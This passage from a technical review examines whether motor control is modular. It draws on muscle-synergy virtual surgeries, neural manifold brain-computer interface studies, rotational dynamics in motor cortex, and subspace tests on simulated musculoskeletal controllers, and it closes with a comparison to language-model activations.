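In 2013 Denise Berger, d'Avella and colleagues published a test that does not depend on stimulation. Participants pushed against a fixed handle and controlled a cursor with their muscle activity, recorded as EMG. The computer used the table $M$ to estimate force from the EMG, so the experimenters could change each muscle's effect on the cursor by changing the table. They call this a virtual surgery because its effect is like moving a muscle's tendon to a new place.

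There were two kinds of surgery, compatible and incompatible. After a compatible surgery, the person could still move the cursor anywhere in the plane by combining their existing synergies differently. After an incompatible surgery, no combination of those synergies could do this, although the individual muscles still could. A simplified example has two synergies, A and B, each with two muscles, and a cursor that moves only right and up.

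| Muscle | Before | After compatible surgery | After incompatible surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | right | up | right |
| A2 | right | up | up |
| B1 | up | right | up |
| B2 | up | right | right |

*A constructed example. Every muscle is equally strong.*

Before surgery, synergy A moves the cursor right. After the compatible surgery, synergy B does, so the person only has to swap the two. After the incompatible surgery, both synergies move the cursor diagonally, and no mixture of them moves it straight right. Muscles A1 and B2 together would, but they belong to different synergies.

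If the nervous system set each muscle separately, the incompatible surgery in this example should be no harder to learn than the compatible one. Moving right after the incompatible surgery requires changing only two muscles instead of four, and the cursor initially misses the target by 45 degrees instead of 90. But if the nervous system can only choose the amounts of A and B, the incompatible surgery should be much harder, because the nervous system has to break up those groups.

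The experiment can therefore test for modules in a way that recordings of ordinary movement cannot. Before surgery, A1 and A2 may be active together because they share a command or because both push to the right. After the incompatible surgery, they no longer both push to the right, but any shared command remains. On a University of British Columbia project page (2013), the researchers predicted that incompatible surgeries would be harder for a truly modular controller to adapt to.

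Participants adapted far faster after compatible surgeries. *Myoelectric control and virtual reality to enhance motor rehabilitation after stroke* (2024) describes failures to learn the new patterns after incompatible ones. *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation* (2013) lists the faster adaptation, along with the stimulation experiments, as evidence that the nervous system uses synergies as a strategy.

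The groups can be broken, though. Berger, d'Avella and Borzelli (2022), in *Task space exploration improves adaptation after incompatible virtual surgeries*, found that people adapted better to incompatible surgeries if they had explored the space of possible cursor movements. The slow learning could therefore reflect a strong habit of using certain muscles together, as de Rugy and colleagues would expect, rather than a circuit that can only activate them as a group. In either case, people recombine old patterns more easily than they build new ones. The experiment does not show whether those patterns are inborn or learned, or where they are in the nervous system.

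### Muscle activity outside the synergies

A virtual surgery is only as accurate as the synergies the experimenters extracted. With a cut-off of 90 per cent, they treat the remaining 10 per cent of muscle activity as noise. Barradas and colleagues tested whether it is noise.

They recorded ten muscles in each of 15 people and extracted three to five synergies per person. They then designed two surgeries, both incompatible, and each synergy had exactly the same effect on the cursor in one as in the other. After either surgery, the synergies could move the cursor only along a single diagonal line. The "easy" surgery changed the effects of individual muscles as little as possible, and the "hard" one changed them as much as possible. If people used only the extracted synergies, plus random noise, their errors should have been similar after both surgeries.

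Barradas and colleagues examined each person's first eight attempts, before there was much time to learn, and found that the cursor's direction was off by much less after the easy surgery than after the hard one. They then estimated the errors for surgeries based on 1 to 10 synergies. The difference remained significant with up to eight synergies, which on average accounted for 98 per cent of the variance.

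Variance is a squared quantity, so a remainder with 10 per cent of the variance has about 32 per cent of the total's typical size ($\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$), and a remainder with 2 per cent has about 14 per cent. After an incompatible surgery, the synergies produce no movement across the diagonal line, so any movement in that direction comes from the remainder.

This doesn't rule out modules. Barradas and colleagues conclude that current methods miss something and must improve before they can identify the true synergies. But if it takes more than eight synergies to describe ten muscles, using them hardly simplifies the nervous system's task. The result also complicates the 2013 experiment, because compatible and incompatible surgeries may affect the remainder differently, which could explain some of the difference in learning. A repeat of the experiment could match the two kinds of surgery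 for their effect on the remainder as well as for how much they change the muscles.

Dal Bello, Berger and colleagues (2026) encountered the same issue in *A modular architecture for trial-by-trial learning of redundant muscle activity patterns*, which simulates how a modular controller learns. In the model, a compatible surgery was much like a simple rotation of the cursor's movements, but in experiments people find a compatible surgery harder than an ordinary disturbance that pushes the hand sideways. They suggest that muscle activity outside the estimated synergies may cause the difference. Their simulated surgeries used the controller's true synergies, which experimenters can only estimate in people.

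### Exchanging two tendons

A real operation has an effect similar to the incompatible surgery. Philipp, Hara and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale neural adaptation underlying long-term musculoskeletal reorganization*, swapped two tendons in the forearms of two macaques, so that a muscle that had bent the fingers now straightened them, and one that had straightened them now bent them. The muscles that normally work alongside each of these kept their original attachments. This corresponds to swapping A2 and B2 in the simplified example above.

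Philipp and colleagues found that the muscles in each synergy stayed grouped and that the monkeys swapped the timing of whole synergies. If the monkeys controlled each muscle separately, they could have swapped the timing of only the two transferred muscles. Swapping whole synergies suited those two muscles but not the others in their groups, and the monkeys' movements got worse. The time needed to form a grip rose from 198 to 661 milliseconds in the first monkey and from 170 to 316 in the second. Both regained their earlier speed after 40 to 48 days. By then they had reversed the swap and returned to roughly their original muscle activity, with slower adjustments that compensated for the new attachments.

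Economy alone does not easily explain why the groups persisted, because keeping them together made the task harder for several weeks. The evidence comes from only two animals, which performed different grasping tasks because the second animal would not consistently perform the first animal's task. The operation also left most of the forearm unchanged, so the mechanics of the remaining muscles may have helped keep the groups stable.

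## Population activity in motor cortex

Muscle recordings capture only the nervous system's final output. The primary motor cortex (M1), one stage earlier, is the part of the brain most responsible for skilled voluntary movement. A macaque has roughly 500 million neurons in its motor cortex, yet when researchers record about a hundred of them while the animal reaches, some 10 to 12 patterns account for most of their activity. Some researchers think the brain uses these patterns to generate movement.

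### The neural manifold

Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2017) call these patterns neural modes. In their model, the firing rate of neuron $i$ (the number of electrical pulses, or spikes, that it produces per second) is a weighted sum:

$$r_i(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} U_{ik}\, z_k(t)$$

The fixed weight $U_{ik}$ is how strongly neuron $i$ participates in mode $k$, and $z_k(t)$ is how active that mode is at time $t$. The equation has the same form as the one for muscle synergies, except that the weights can be negative. The neural manifold is the set of all activity patterns the modes can produce together, which in this linear version is a subspace. Gallego and colleagues propose that the changing activity of the modes generates movement and doesn't just summarize what the neurons do.

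If so, different movements should draw on similar modes. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, compared the modes across several wrist and reach-to-grasp tasks and found them largely the same. But similar tasks could produce similar activity even if the neurons were able to produce other patterns. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* gives two possible reasons for low-dimensional activity. Most experiments are low-dimensional, or the connections between neurons favour a few patterns. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter has to require an animal to produce activity outside the manifold.

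### A cursor controlled by neurons

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, did this with a brain-computer interface, which moves a cursor according to recorded neural activity. The experimenters choose the rule that converts activity into movement, so they know exactly which neurons control the cursor and can change how those neurons control it. Changing the rule is the neural counterpart of the virtual surgeries on muscles.

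Two macaques moved the cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets, using 85 to 91 units in M1. A unit is the set of spikes picked up by one electrode. Each day, the researchers summarised the units' activity by 10 factors, using factor analysis, a relative of PCA that separates the variation units share from the noise of each unit. A second step converted the factors into the cursor's velocity. Leaving out scaling and the influence of the previous velocity, the rule was

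$$v = KFu$$

where $u$ is the activity of the units, $F$ converts it into 10 factors, and $K$ converts the factors into horizontal and vertical velocity. The researchers then shuffled either the factors or the units:

$$v = K P_{10} F u \qquad\text{or}\qquad v = K F P_{\text{units}}\, u$$

After the factors are shuffled (a within-manifold change), familiar patterns still control the cursor, but each pattern moves it differently. Shuffling the units (an outside-manifold change) makes the cursor depend on combinations of unit activity that rarely occur. As an extreme example, suppose two units always rise and fall together. The monkey can control a cursor that follows the sum of their activity, but a cursor that follows the difference stays still until the monkey learns to activate one unit without the other.

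The monkeys had up to 600 attempts in a session. They regained good control after within-manifold changes, but their performance stayed poor after outside-manifold ones. When the original rule returned, they briefly did worse if the change had been within the manifold, a sign that they had learned the new rule. There was no such dip after outside-manifold changes.

Sadtler and colleagues also ruled out several simpler explanations. The two kinds of change were equally disruptive at first, tilted the rule by similar angles, and required similar changes in individual units' preferred directions. For the second monkey, the researchers shuffled ten groups of units instead of single units, so each kind of change had 3,628,800 possible versions. Barrett and colleagues take the result as evidence that manifolds are functional structure and not just a by-product of correlations.

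Matching the initial difficulty was important because a larger error after an outside-manifold change doesn't by itself show a constraint. In the simulated network of *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, errors were larger after such a change whether or not the model confined the network's activity to a manifold.

The constraint in the monkeys may also lie outside M1. Some modellers suggest that an animal learns a new rule by re-aiming, which means that it might intend a movement to the left in order to move the cursor up. Each intended movement evokes its own pattern in M1, and the animal searches for one that works. It can usually find one after a within-manifold change, but there may be none that works well after an outside-manifold change. If they are right, the manifold is narrow because the animal has few kinds of movement to intend,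 and the wiring within M1 might permit many more patterns.

### Learning over several days

According to the Simons Foundation's *Neural ‘Recycling’ Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018), a later analysis by Matthew Golub, Byron Yu and others found that monkeys learn over short periods by linking existing activity patterns to new cursor movements, rather than by producing new patterns. Re-aiming would have the same effect.

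Sadtler and colleagues had suggested that adapting to outside-manifold changes might be slower, like learning a skill, and might become possible with several days of practice. Emily Oby and colleagues confirmed this in *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning* (2019). After several days of training, monkeys learned to control the cursor under these changes using new activity patterns.

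The manifold therefore limits what a monkey can learn in an afternoon, but it doesn't limit M1 permanently. The limit could come from fixed groups of neurons that learning slowly rewires, or from a strong habit of using neurons together. The same ambiguity applies to the incompatible virtual surgeries, which people learned better after exploring.

### A cap on dimension from the task

The brain-computer interface experiments concern what monkeys can learn, but they do not explain why activity during an ordinary reach has so few dimensions. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, proposed that the task and the smoothness of the activity may be enough to explain this. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, developed the theory for activity averaged over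 repeated trials.

Suppose a reach lasts for a time $T$, and the pattern across neurons needs a time of about $\tau$ to change appreciably. The activity can then turn in a new direction only about $T/\tau$ times. Gao and colleagues call the resulting limit the neural task complexity (NTC):

$$\text{NTC} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{T}{\tau}$$

For a reach of 600 milliseconds with $\tau = 120$ milliseconds, the participation ratio of the averaged activity can't exceed $0.80 \times 600/120 = 4$, whether the experimenter records a hundred neurons or all 500 million.

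The formula is easy to check for a path that is random except for being smooth. Let the patterns at two moments a time $s$ apart have a correlation of $e^{-s^2/\tau^2}$. The participation ratio is one divided by the average squared correlation over all pairs of moments. If $T$ is much longer than $\tau$, that average is

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-2s^2/\tau^2}\,ds = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\frac{\tau}{T}$$

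and its reciprocal is the NTC. A path with no structure beyond smoothness therefore reaches the cap.

Adding another task variable multiplies the cap by a factor of the same form, $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the variable's range divided by the distance over which activity stays similar. If monkeys reach in all directions, the range is $2\pi$ radians and the cap becomes $4T/(\tau\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is that distance, the correlation length. Gao and colleagues tested this on recordings from two monkeys.

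| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 109 | 42 |
| Correlation time $\tau$ | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Correlation length $\Delta$ | 1.82 radians | 1.91 radians |
| Cap (NTC) | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured participation ratio | 7.1 | 4.6 |

*Values from Gao and colleagues, for reaches of 600 milliseconds in eight directions.*

The measured dimension was far below the number of neurons but fairly close to the cap, and it hardly changed when the researchers discarded a third or two-thirds of monkey H's neurons. They conclude that the activity is about as complex as its smoothness and the task allow. *How the brain might work* (2017) goes further and warns that low-dimensional signals in the brain may be an artefact of overly simple tasks.

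The measured values are 32 and 47 per cent below the cap, so other constraints may also contribute. The cap also assumes that neural activity is smooth without explaining why. Gao and colleagues estimate $\tau$ and $\Delta$ from the activity itself, so the circuit's wiring could be the reason it is smooth. The cap also doesn't explain the results of Sadtler and colleagues. It applies to the activity an animal produces in a given task, whereas their monkeys failed to produce other activity even when a reward depended on it.

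### More neurons, more dimensions

The theory predicts that recording more neurons in a simple task won't reveal more dimensions. But in 2024 Jason Manley and colleagues reported that across the mouse cortex as a whole, the measured dimension kept growing with the number of neurons, up to about a million. World Wide's *Information Capacity*, the abstract of a neuroscience talk, reports that the activity of 20,000 neurons in awake mice was also high-dimensional, and that the variances of its components followed a power law.

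The two findings are compatible. Gao and colleagues' limit applies to activity averaged over repetitions of a short task, while Manley and colleagues measured ongoing activity without averaging it. The limit is much higher for a long recording of varied behaviour.

A power law also makes the measured dimension depend on the size of the recording. Suppose the $n$-th component has a variance of $1/n$. If a recording resolves 100 components, the participation ratio is 16, and the first ten components account for 56 per cent of the variance. If it resolves a million, the ratio is 126, and the first ten account for 20 per cent. A small recording of such a system would look low-dimensional even though the structure does not end at any particular component. However, the recordings that show a power law come from mice, and mostly from outside motor cortex.

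### The dispute over rotations

Researchers also disagree about the form of M1 activity. In 2012 Mark Churchland and colleagues reported that the state of the population rotates during a reach. They looked for planes in which the activity $x$ best fits the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Mx, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\omega \\ \omega & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Churchland and colleagues described population activity in primary motor cortex (M1) with a rule in which the current state alone determines what happens next, and the state rotates at a constant rate $\omega$. The activity rotated in the same direction for different reaches. They took this as evidence that M1 is a dynamical system, which generates movement from its own changing state instead of encoding quantities such as direction or speed.

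Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, of rotation dynamics, argued that rotations show little more than neurons peaking in a consistent order. They reanalysed Churchland's data and obtained similar rotations from arbitrary simulated neurons that peaked one after another. The reason is simple if each neuron follows the same wave with its own delay $\varphi_i$:

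$$\cos(\omega t - \varphi_i) = \cos\varphi_i \cos\omega t + \sin\varphi_i \sin\omega t$$

The population's activity is then a sum of two fixed patterns, $\cos\varphi_i$ and $\sin\varphi_i$, whose strengths over time are $\cos\omega t$ and $\sin\omega t$. Plotting one strength against the other gives a circle. The equation for rotation fits perfectly, even though no neuron influences any other. Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, suggest that neurons could be active in such an order because a wave of activity travels across the cortex and reaches some before others.

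Smoothness could also cause the rotations, as it can cause phantom oscillations. Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham developed a test for such explanations in 2017. *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, an editorial on their method, cites the motor cortex rotations as a prominent example. The method generates random surrogate datasets with the same averages and the same covariances across times, neurons and conditions as the recordings, and the researcher runs the original analysis on each one. The motor cortex recordings fitted the equation for rotation significantly better than the surrogates did, so smoothness and ordinary correlations don't fully explain the rotations.

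This result doesn't settle the dispute with Lebedev and colleagues, because the surrogates needn't preserve the order in which neurons peak. If the conditions in the sequence of delayed waves above are independent of one another, a surrogate keeps the two patterns across neurons and the two waves over time, but combines them at random in each condition. The path becomes an ellipse that is equally likely to run clockwise or anticlockwise. No single $M$ fits both directions, so a single $M$ would fit a mere sequence better than its surrogates too.

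Two other studies address whether M1 generates the rotations. In *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure*, Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016) compared how well the activity can be described by a few patterns across neurons or by a few patterns across conditions. In idealised models, patterns across neurons describe the activity better if it encodes external variables, while patterns across conditions describe it better if it follows internal dynamics. Among the existing models they tested, only dynamical ones matched M1.

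But the system that produces those dynamics may include the body. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, experimenters pushed monkeys' arms out of position and found rotations in both motor cortex and somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body. A feedback loop from the brain to the arm and back through the senses could produce these rotations.

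Neither side's account implies modules. A rotation needs two dimensions that continually drive each other, so removing either would stop it. Each rotating plane could therefore be one module at most, and to establish that it is one, researchers would have to show that removing it leaves other functions intact.

### One force and several subskills

*Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* (Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues, preprint, September 2025) tested the manifold claim with a task that is physically simple but hard to do well. Macaques pushed on a fixed handle, and the force set the height of a Pac-Man icon, which had to follow a scrolling path of dots. The paths required 11 or 12 different force profiles, including steady forces, ramps, and waves of up to three cycles per second. A monkey can correct errors as they arise on slow profiles but has to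 prepare the pattern in advance on fast ones. Amematsro and colleagues call such abilities subskills.

| | Constrained manifold | Flexible repertoire |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of activity in this task | Lower than in reaching | High, because the task needs several subskills |
| Directions that different subskills use | The same | Partly different |
| Activity for equal force but different subskills | Nearly the same | Different |
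| Variance along the direction that predicts force | Large | Small |

*Predictions from Amematsro and colleagues.*

The researchers recorded 1,257 neurons in one monkey and 864 in the other, pooled over many sessions. In both monkeys, more than 75 principal components were needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance. The researchers also recorded 134 motor units, each of which mirrors the spikes of one motor neuron in the spinal cord, and four components were enough to explain the same share of their variance. The direction that predicted force accounted for at most 13 per cent of the variance in primary motor cortex, compared with up to 73 per cent in the motor units.

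The count of 75 is consistent with Gao and colleagues' cap, because long and varied force profiles raise the cap. If each of 12 unrelated profiles lasted four seconds and $\tau$ were 130 milliseconds, the cap would be about 295. The count alone can't show that the monkeys used several subskills. The comparison with motor units is more informative, because it shows that the task permits very simple activity.

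The directions are better evidence. Amematsro and colleagues used an alignment index that is 1 if two sets of profiles share all their dimensions and 0 if they share none. Steady forces and fast waves scored 0.14 in one monkey and 0.35 in the other. Slow waves and slow ramps, which probably need the same subskills, scored 0.81 in both monkeys. Shared subskills could also explain why Gallego and colleagues found the same modes in different tasks.

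In a second experiment, pushing harder moved the icon down instead of up. The researchers inverted the paths as well, so the monkeys had to produce the same forces but correct their errors in the opposite way. The activity traced nearly the same shape as before, but in a different region of neural state space and in partly different dimensions. When the researchers instead changed the scale, so that one monkey had to push up to 67 per cent harder for the same height, its activity changed far less. The inverted task used dots of another colour, so Amematsro and colleagues can't fully exclude an effect of what the monkeys saw. They consider it unlikely because different visual cues for the same reach had not changed M1 activity in earlier work.

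*An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding* describes a similar picture, in which motor cortex has many dozens or even hundreds of factors. A manifold may still describe activity well within one subskill. Amematsro and colleagues accept this, and add that if a monkey's task suits only one existing subskill, the monkey would be confined to that subskill until learning changed it. On this reading, the monkeys in Sadtler and colleagues' study were confined by the subskill they were using.

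### Candidate modules in M1

The brain-computer interface experiments identified a subspace that is hard to leave, but they can't identify parts within it. Factor analysis writes the activity as $\Lambda z$, where the columns of $\Lambda$ are the patterns and $z$ their strengths. For any rotation $R$,

$$\Lambda z = (\Lambda R)(R^{\top} z)$$

so infinitely many sets of ten patterns describe the same manifold equally well. The monkeys' difficulty in leaving it fits a single integrated circuit as well as it fits ten modules.

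Amematsro and colleagues found more specific candidates for modules. Their method, which is biased towards factors active only part of the time, found about 26 factors in one monkey and 24 in the other. A typical force profile engaged six or seven. One group of factors was active when force rose slowly and another when it fell slowly, and a slow wave engaged the two groups in turn. The method's bias alone doesn't explain the intermittent factors, because the same method found none in the motor units.

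The researchers removed the slow-rise factors from their calculation but did not disrupt the corresponding activity in the monkey's brain. The calculation then predicted slowly rising forces less well, which shows how it uses the factors but not whether the monkey needs them. A test for modules would disrupt M1 activity along those directions while the monkey pushes. If the slow-rise factors form a module, the monkey should fail on slow rises but still manage fast waves. Disrupting the factors for fast waves should have the opposite effect.

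If these groups turn out to be modules, low dimensionality is a poor way to identify them. Activity would have few dimensions in a task that engages one or two groups and many in a task that engages all of them, so a low count would mean that the experiment had used little of the repertoire.

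## Networks that control simulated muscles, and the limits of the comparison

Amematsro and colleagues could remove factors only from a calculation, not from a monkey's brain. In a simulation, an artificial network controls the body, and researchers can change the network's commands before they reach the muscles. If the network controls the body through a few patterns, the body should still move well when the muscles receive only those patterns.

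### Control subspace inactivation

In 2024 Alberto Chiappa and colleagues introduced a test of this kind, control subspace inactivation (CSI), for networks that rolled two balls around in a simulated hand. At each step of the simulation, the network receives the state of the hand and the balls and returns one activation for each muscle. The test works as follows:

1. Run the trained network and record its muscle commands.
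2. Apply PCA to the recording.
3. Run the network again, but pass on only the part of each command that lies along the first $k$ components.
4. Repeat this for different values of $k$ and score how well the hand does its task.

In the usual form of PCA, if $a_t$ is the command at time $t$, $\bar a$ is the average command, and the columns of $V_k$ are the first $k$ components, the muscles receive

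$$\bar a + V_k V_k^{\top}(a_t - \bar a)$$

Explained variance measures how closely this shortened command resembles the original, while CSI measures whether it still performs the task. The two results can differ sharply. Suppose two opposing muscles hold an ankle steady, with activations $c + d$ and $c - d$. The shared part $c$ stiffens the joint and has a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference $d$ corrects the person's balance and has a standard deviation of 0.02. If $c$ and $d$ vary independently, one component accounts for 99 per cent of the variance, but it contains only $c$. Someone whose muscles received only that component could not correct a tilt and would fall.

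Errors can also build up during the test, because each command depends on where the previous one left the body. The network may correct a small error, or the error may grow until the hand drops a ball. A researcher who only reconstructs a recording sees neither outcome.

CSI shows how many components are enough for a task, not whether they form separate parts.

### One network for fourteen tasks

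The test is more informative when one network performs many tasks, because the researcher can then ask whether the tasks share components. An, Chiappa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer called Arnold to control four simulated body parts in 14 tasks, from pointing a finger to walking. As Arnold attempted each task, it learned to imitate the muscle commands that an expert network for that task would have given. The researchers then improved some of the experts and had Arnold imitate them again. On average, Arnold ended up performing slightly better than the original experts.

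The CSI analysis covered the 11 tasks that used the same hand, which has 39 muscles. Relatively few components from a single task were enough for full performance, especially in reaching, but Arnold needed substantially more when the components came from all 11 tasks pooled together. NMF gave similar results to PCA. In both cases, explained variance suggested fewer components than CSI did.

Some increase was unavoidable, because if two tasks each need five dimensions and share three, a subspace that serves both needs seven. Direct comparisons are therefore better evidence than the increase that the subspaces do not transfer between tasks. An and colleagues measured the angles between the subspaces and how well the components from one task explained the muscle activity in another. The subspaces differed far more between tasks than between versions of Arnold or between Arnold and the experts.

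A large network might have room for a separate solution to every task, so An and colleagues also trained three smaller ones. These still did well on all but the hardest tasks, and their muscle patterns were just as specific to each task. The researchers conclude that this specificity reflects the tasks rather than spare capacity in the network.

Imitation could produce the same result. Each expert was a separate network trained for a single task, so nothing required two experts to use the same muscle patterns. A network that copies the experts faithfully reproduces their patterns whatever its size, which would also explain why Arnold resembled them so closely. The researchers acknowledge that their training method may be partly responsible. A network that learned all the tasks from rewards alone would be a better test. The one they trained this way reached only 47 per cent of the experts'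 performance overall, but it reached 83 per cent on the five finger-reaching tasks, so they could compare its muscle patterns across those tasks.

### Needed by the network or by the task

A network may fail under CSI because it was never trained with shortened commands, even if the remaining components are sufficient for the task. An and colleagues therefore restricted simpler, single-task networks to a few dimensions and continued to train them. With reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from a numerical reward, the networks for some of the easier tasks, including two versions of the ball-rolling task, recovered with fewer dimensions than CSI had indicated. On the hardest tasks, reinforcement learning made performance worse, probably because the training was unstable. Further imitation training made little difference on most tasks.

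The researchers therefore treat CSI as an upper bound on the number of dimensions that control requires. But they also conclude that explained variance systematically underestimates that number, which an upper bound cannot establish. If explained variance gives 8 components and CSI gives 15, the task might need 15, 10 or even 6. CSI does establish that the trained network relies on components with little variance.

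Arnold's muscle patterns may also be the wrong place to look for shared parts. After training on ten tasks, the network learned four new ones much faster than a network that started from random weights, so it reused something. An and colleagues suggest that general strategies may exist earlier in the network than the muscle commands. Ablations could test this, for example by removing a subspace of Arnold's internal activations and scoring the network on all 14 tasks.

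### The penalty kick

*MyoChallenge 2025* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams trained networks to play table tennis or take penalty kicks with simulated muscles. The simulated football player had legs and a trunk but no arms. The team that won the football event came from the same EPFL laboratory in Switzerland that built Arnold, so the two sets of results are not independent.

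The team started with a walking controller trained to imitate human movement, from *Reinforcement learning-based motion imitation for physiologically plausible musculoskeletal motor control* (Simos, Chiappa and Mathis, 2025). They trained it to walk to a target and then to kick a ball. They then recorded 292 control signals over 1,000 episodes, although the paper says the model has 290 muscles and doesn't explain the other two signals. Fifty principal components explained 95.03 per cent of the variance in the signals, but the controller needed at least 120 to reach 95 per cent of its normal performance.

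The exact figure of 120 is uncertain. The player scored about 34 per cent of its penalties, so if performance means goals, the threshold was 32.3 per cent. Even over 1,000 attempts, a success rate near 34 per cent has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, about as large as the gap between that rate and the threshold. The paper also does not report a score for 50 components, which would show how much the missing 5 per cent of the variance matters. Because the team did not retrain the player with fewer components, the figure applies to this controller rather than to penalty kicks in general.

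Even 120 components are far fewer than 292, but the body's mechanics and the benefit of saving effort could explain the difference. The skeleton has 46 degrees of freedom, so 46 numbers are enough to specify the torques at all its joints in any one posture. A fixed set of 46 muscle patterns might not be enough for a whole kick, because each muscle's leverage changes as the joints move. The rewards used to train the original walking controller also penalised muscle activity, and saving effort can make muscles work together even without shared wiring.

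Wang and colleagues argue that low-dimensional commands are a consequence of good control, not a requirement for it. The evidence fits the first claim, since the commands were concentrated in a few components although the team never restricted them. The second claim is harder to judge. The player performed worse with fewer than 120 components, so it was not controlling its muscles through 50 patterns. But the team did have to narrow the search in another way, because a network trained to kick from scratch failed completely. The original walking controller had imitated 1.8 hours of recorded human movement, which may have narrowed the search in the way other researchers think synergies do.

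### Three ways to return a ball

The table tennis teams used different kinds of commands, so their results allow a rough comparison of those commands. Each network controlled 273 muscles in the trunk and one arm.

| Team | What the network chose | Balls returned | Muscle effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActingAI | 32 joint positions | 64% | 0.13 |
| BioSyn | Strengths of learned synergies | 60% | 0.13 |
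| LNSGroup | Muscle commands, without learned synergies | 61% | 0.85 |

*Results of the final round, from Wang and colleagues. Effort is the average squared muscle activation.*

With 100 test balls per team, each success rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the differences between the three teams' success rates could be due to chance. LNSGroup's player used more than six times as much effort. The teams also differed in their training methods and rewards, so synergies may not explain the difference in effort.

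ActingAI's method shows how commands can have few dimensions without muscle synergies. Its network chose target joint positions, and a formula based on the mechanics of the body converted them into muscle activations. Because the formula accounts for the current posture, the same change in joint position can require different proportions of muscle activity in different postures. The method therefore controlled 273 muscles with 32 numbers, without activating the muscles in fixed groups.

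Grouping muscles does not guarantee success either. *DynSyn* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) proposed learning control through synergy-like muscle groups, but LNSGroup found that this method could not directly solve table tennis.

### Synergies built into a walking controller

The case for synergies looks stronger when the aim is to move like a person. *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared two controllers for a simulated body with 90 muscles. One controlled every muscle separately. The other controlled the 40 muscles of each leg only through ten synergies, and the trunk and pelvis through ten separate commands. Both learned from the same rewards, which favoured steady speed and low effort, and penalised falls and overextended joints.

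The synergy controller walked more like a person. The researchers compared both controllers' muscle activity with human EMG in eight leg muscles. The synergy controller's match was within the range found between different people for all eight, while the independent controller's was outside that range for five. The synergies also reduced unnatural knee movements. But the independent controller improved sooner and earned a higher final reward, the quantity both controllers were trained to maximise.

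The ten synergies were extracted from estimated muscle activity, not measured activity. Park and colleagues recorded one man's movements and the forces under his feet during ten short walks. They then calculated the muscle activity that would have produced those movements with the least effort, and extracted the synergies from that. Minimising effort can create synergies by itself, as in the model of the elbow, so these ten need not correspond to anything in the man's nervous system.

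The synergies also gave the controller information about human walking that the other controller lacked. The improvement could come from that information, from the smaller number of dimensions, or from both. A third controller with ten different patterns, such as the same synergies with their weights shuffled among the muscles, would help separate the two explanations. If it walked as naturally as the synergy controller, the number of dimensions would be responsible.

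Arnold provides a second comparison because it has no built-in synergies. In nine leg muscles, the muscle activity it produced during walking matched human EMG better than that of the specialist walking controller it had learned from, but less well than people match one another. Four components accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variance in 14 leg muscles, and some of them grouped muscles in ways familiar from studies of human walking. A network without built-in synergies can therefore produce realistic, low-dimensional muscle activity, at least if it learned from a controller that had imitated human movement.

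### Muscle commands and internal activations

Low-dimensional muscle activity and low-dimensional activations in language models raise similar questions. But muscle commands are a controller's output, while the residual stream is an internal state that later layers can still transform, which weakens the analogy. Two tasks that use different muscle patterns may still share most of their internal computation, as Arnold's faster learning suggests. The scores that a language model gives to possible next words would be a closer counterpart to muscle commands.

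Muscles are also fixed physical channels. The biceps is the same muscle in every experiment, and a synergy is a claim about which muscles belong together. A direction in the residual stream has no such anchor. Suppose a feed-forward step adds $W_{\text{out}} f(W_{\text{in}} h)$ to the activation $h$, and someone rotates every activation by a matrix $Q$. If they also replace the weights by $W_{\text{in}} Q^{\top}$ and $Q W_{\text{out}}$, the step now adds

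$$Q W_{\text{out}} f(W_{\text{in}} Q^{\top} Q h) = Q W_{\text{out}} f(W_{\text{in}} h)$$

which is the old result, rotated. With matching changes to the other layers, and apart from details of how each layer rescales its input, the model would produce exactly the same text. Its architecture therefore gives little reason to prefer one set of coordinates. In practice training does single some out, as the massive activations in a few fixed coordinates show.

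Because of this difference, a researcher can look for muscle modules by finding which muscles act together, but in a residual stream they must also search for the right directions, as Saha and colleagues did with rotations and other invertible maps. The neurons inside a feed-forward step are more like muscles because the function $f$ acts on each one separately, so an arbitrary rotation of them would change what the network computes. But even neurons lack a fixed identity across networks. Barrett and colleagues cite a comparison of networks that had learned the same task from different random starting points, in which the units spanned overlapping subspaces but the individual neurons differed.

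### Pulling and cancelling

Muscles can pull but not push, so their activity is never negative. To reverse a movement, the nervous system has to activate an opposing muscle. A network, by contrast, can reverse a signal in the residual stream by adding the opposite vector, and two contributions can cancel completely.

NMF therefore suits muscles better than a residual stream. The sign of the data also changes what counts as a close match. If the activations of many muscles were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, two patterns would have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, because the average product of two such numbers is $1/4$ and the average square is $1/3$. For residual-stream vectors with random signs, the expected similarity is zero. A similarity of 0.75 between two muscle patterns may therefore be due to chance, while the same value between two directions in a language model would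 be far above chance. This makes the two kinds of result harder to compare, but measuring each against a suitable baseline would solve the problem.

### Bodies, prompts and wiring

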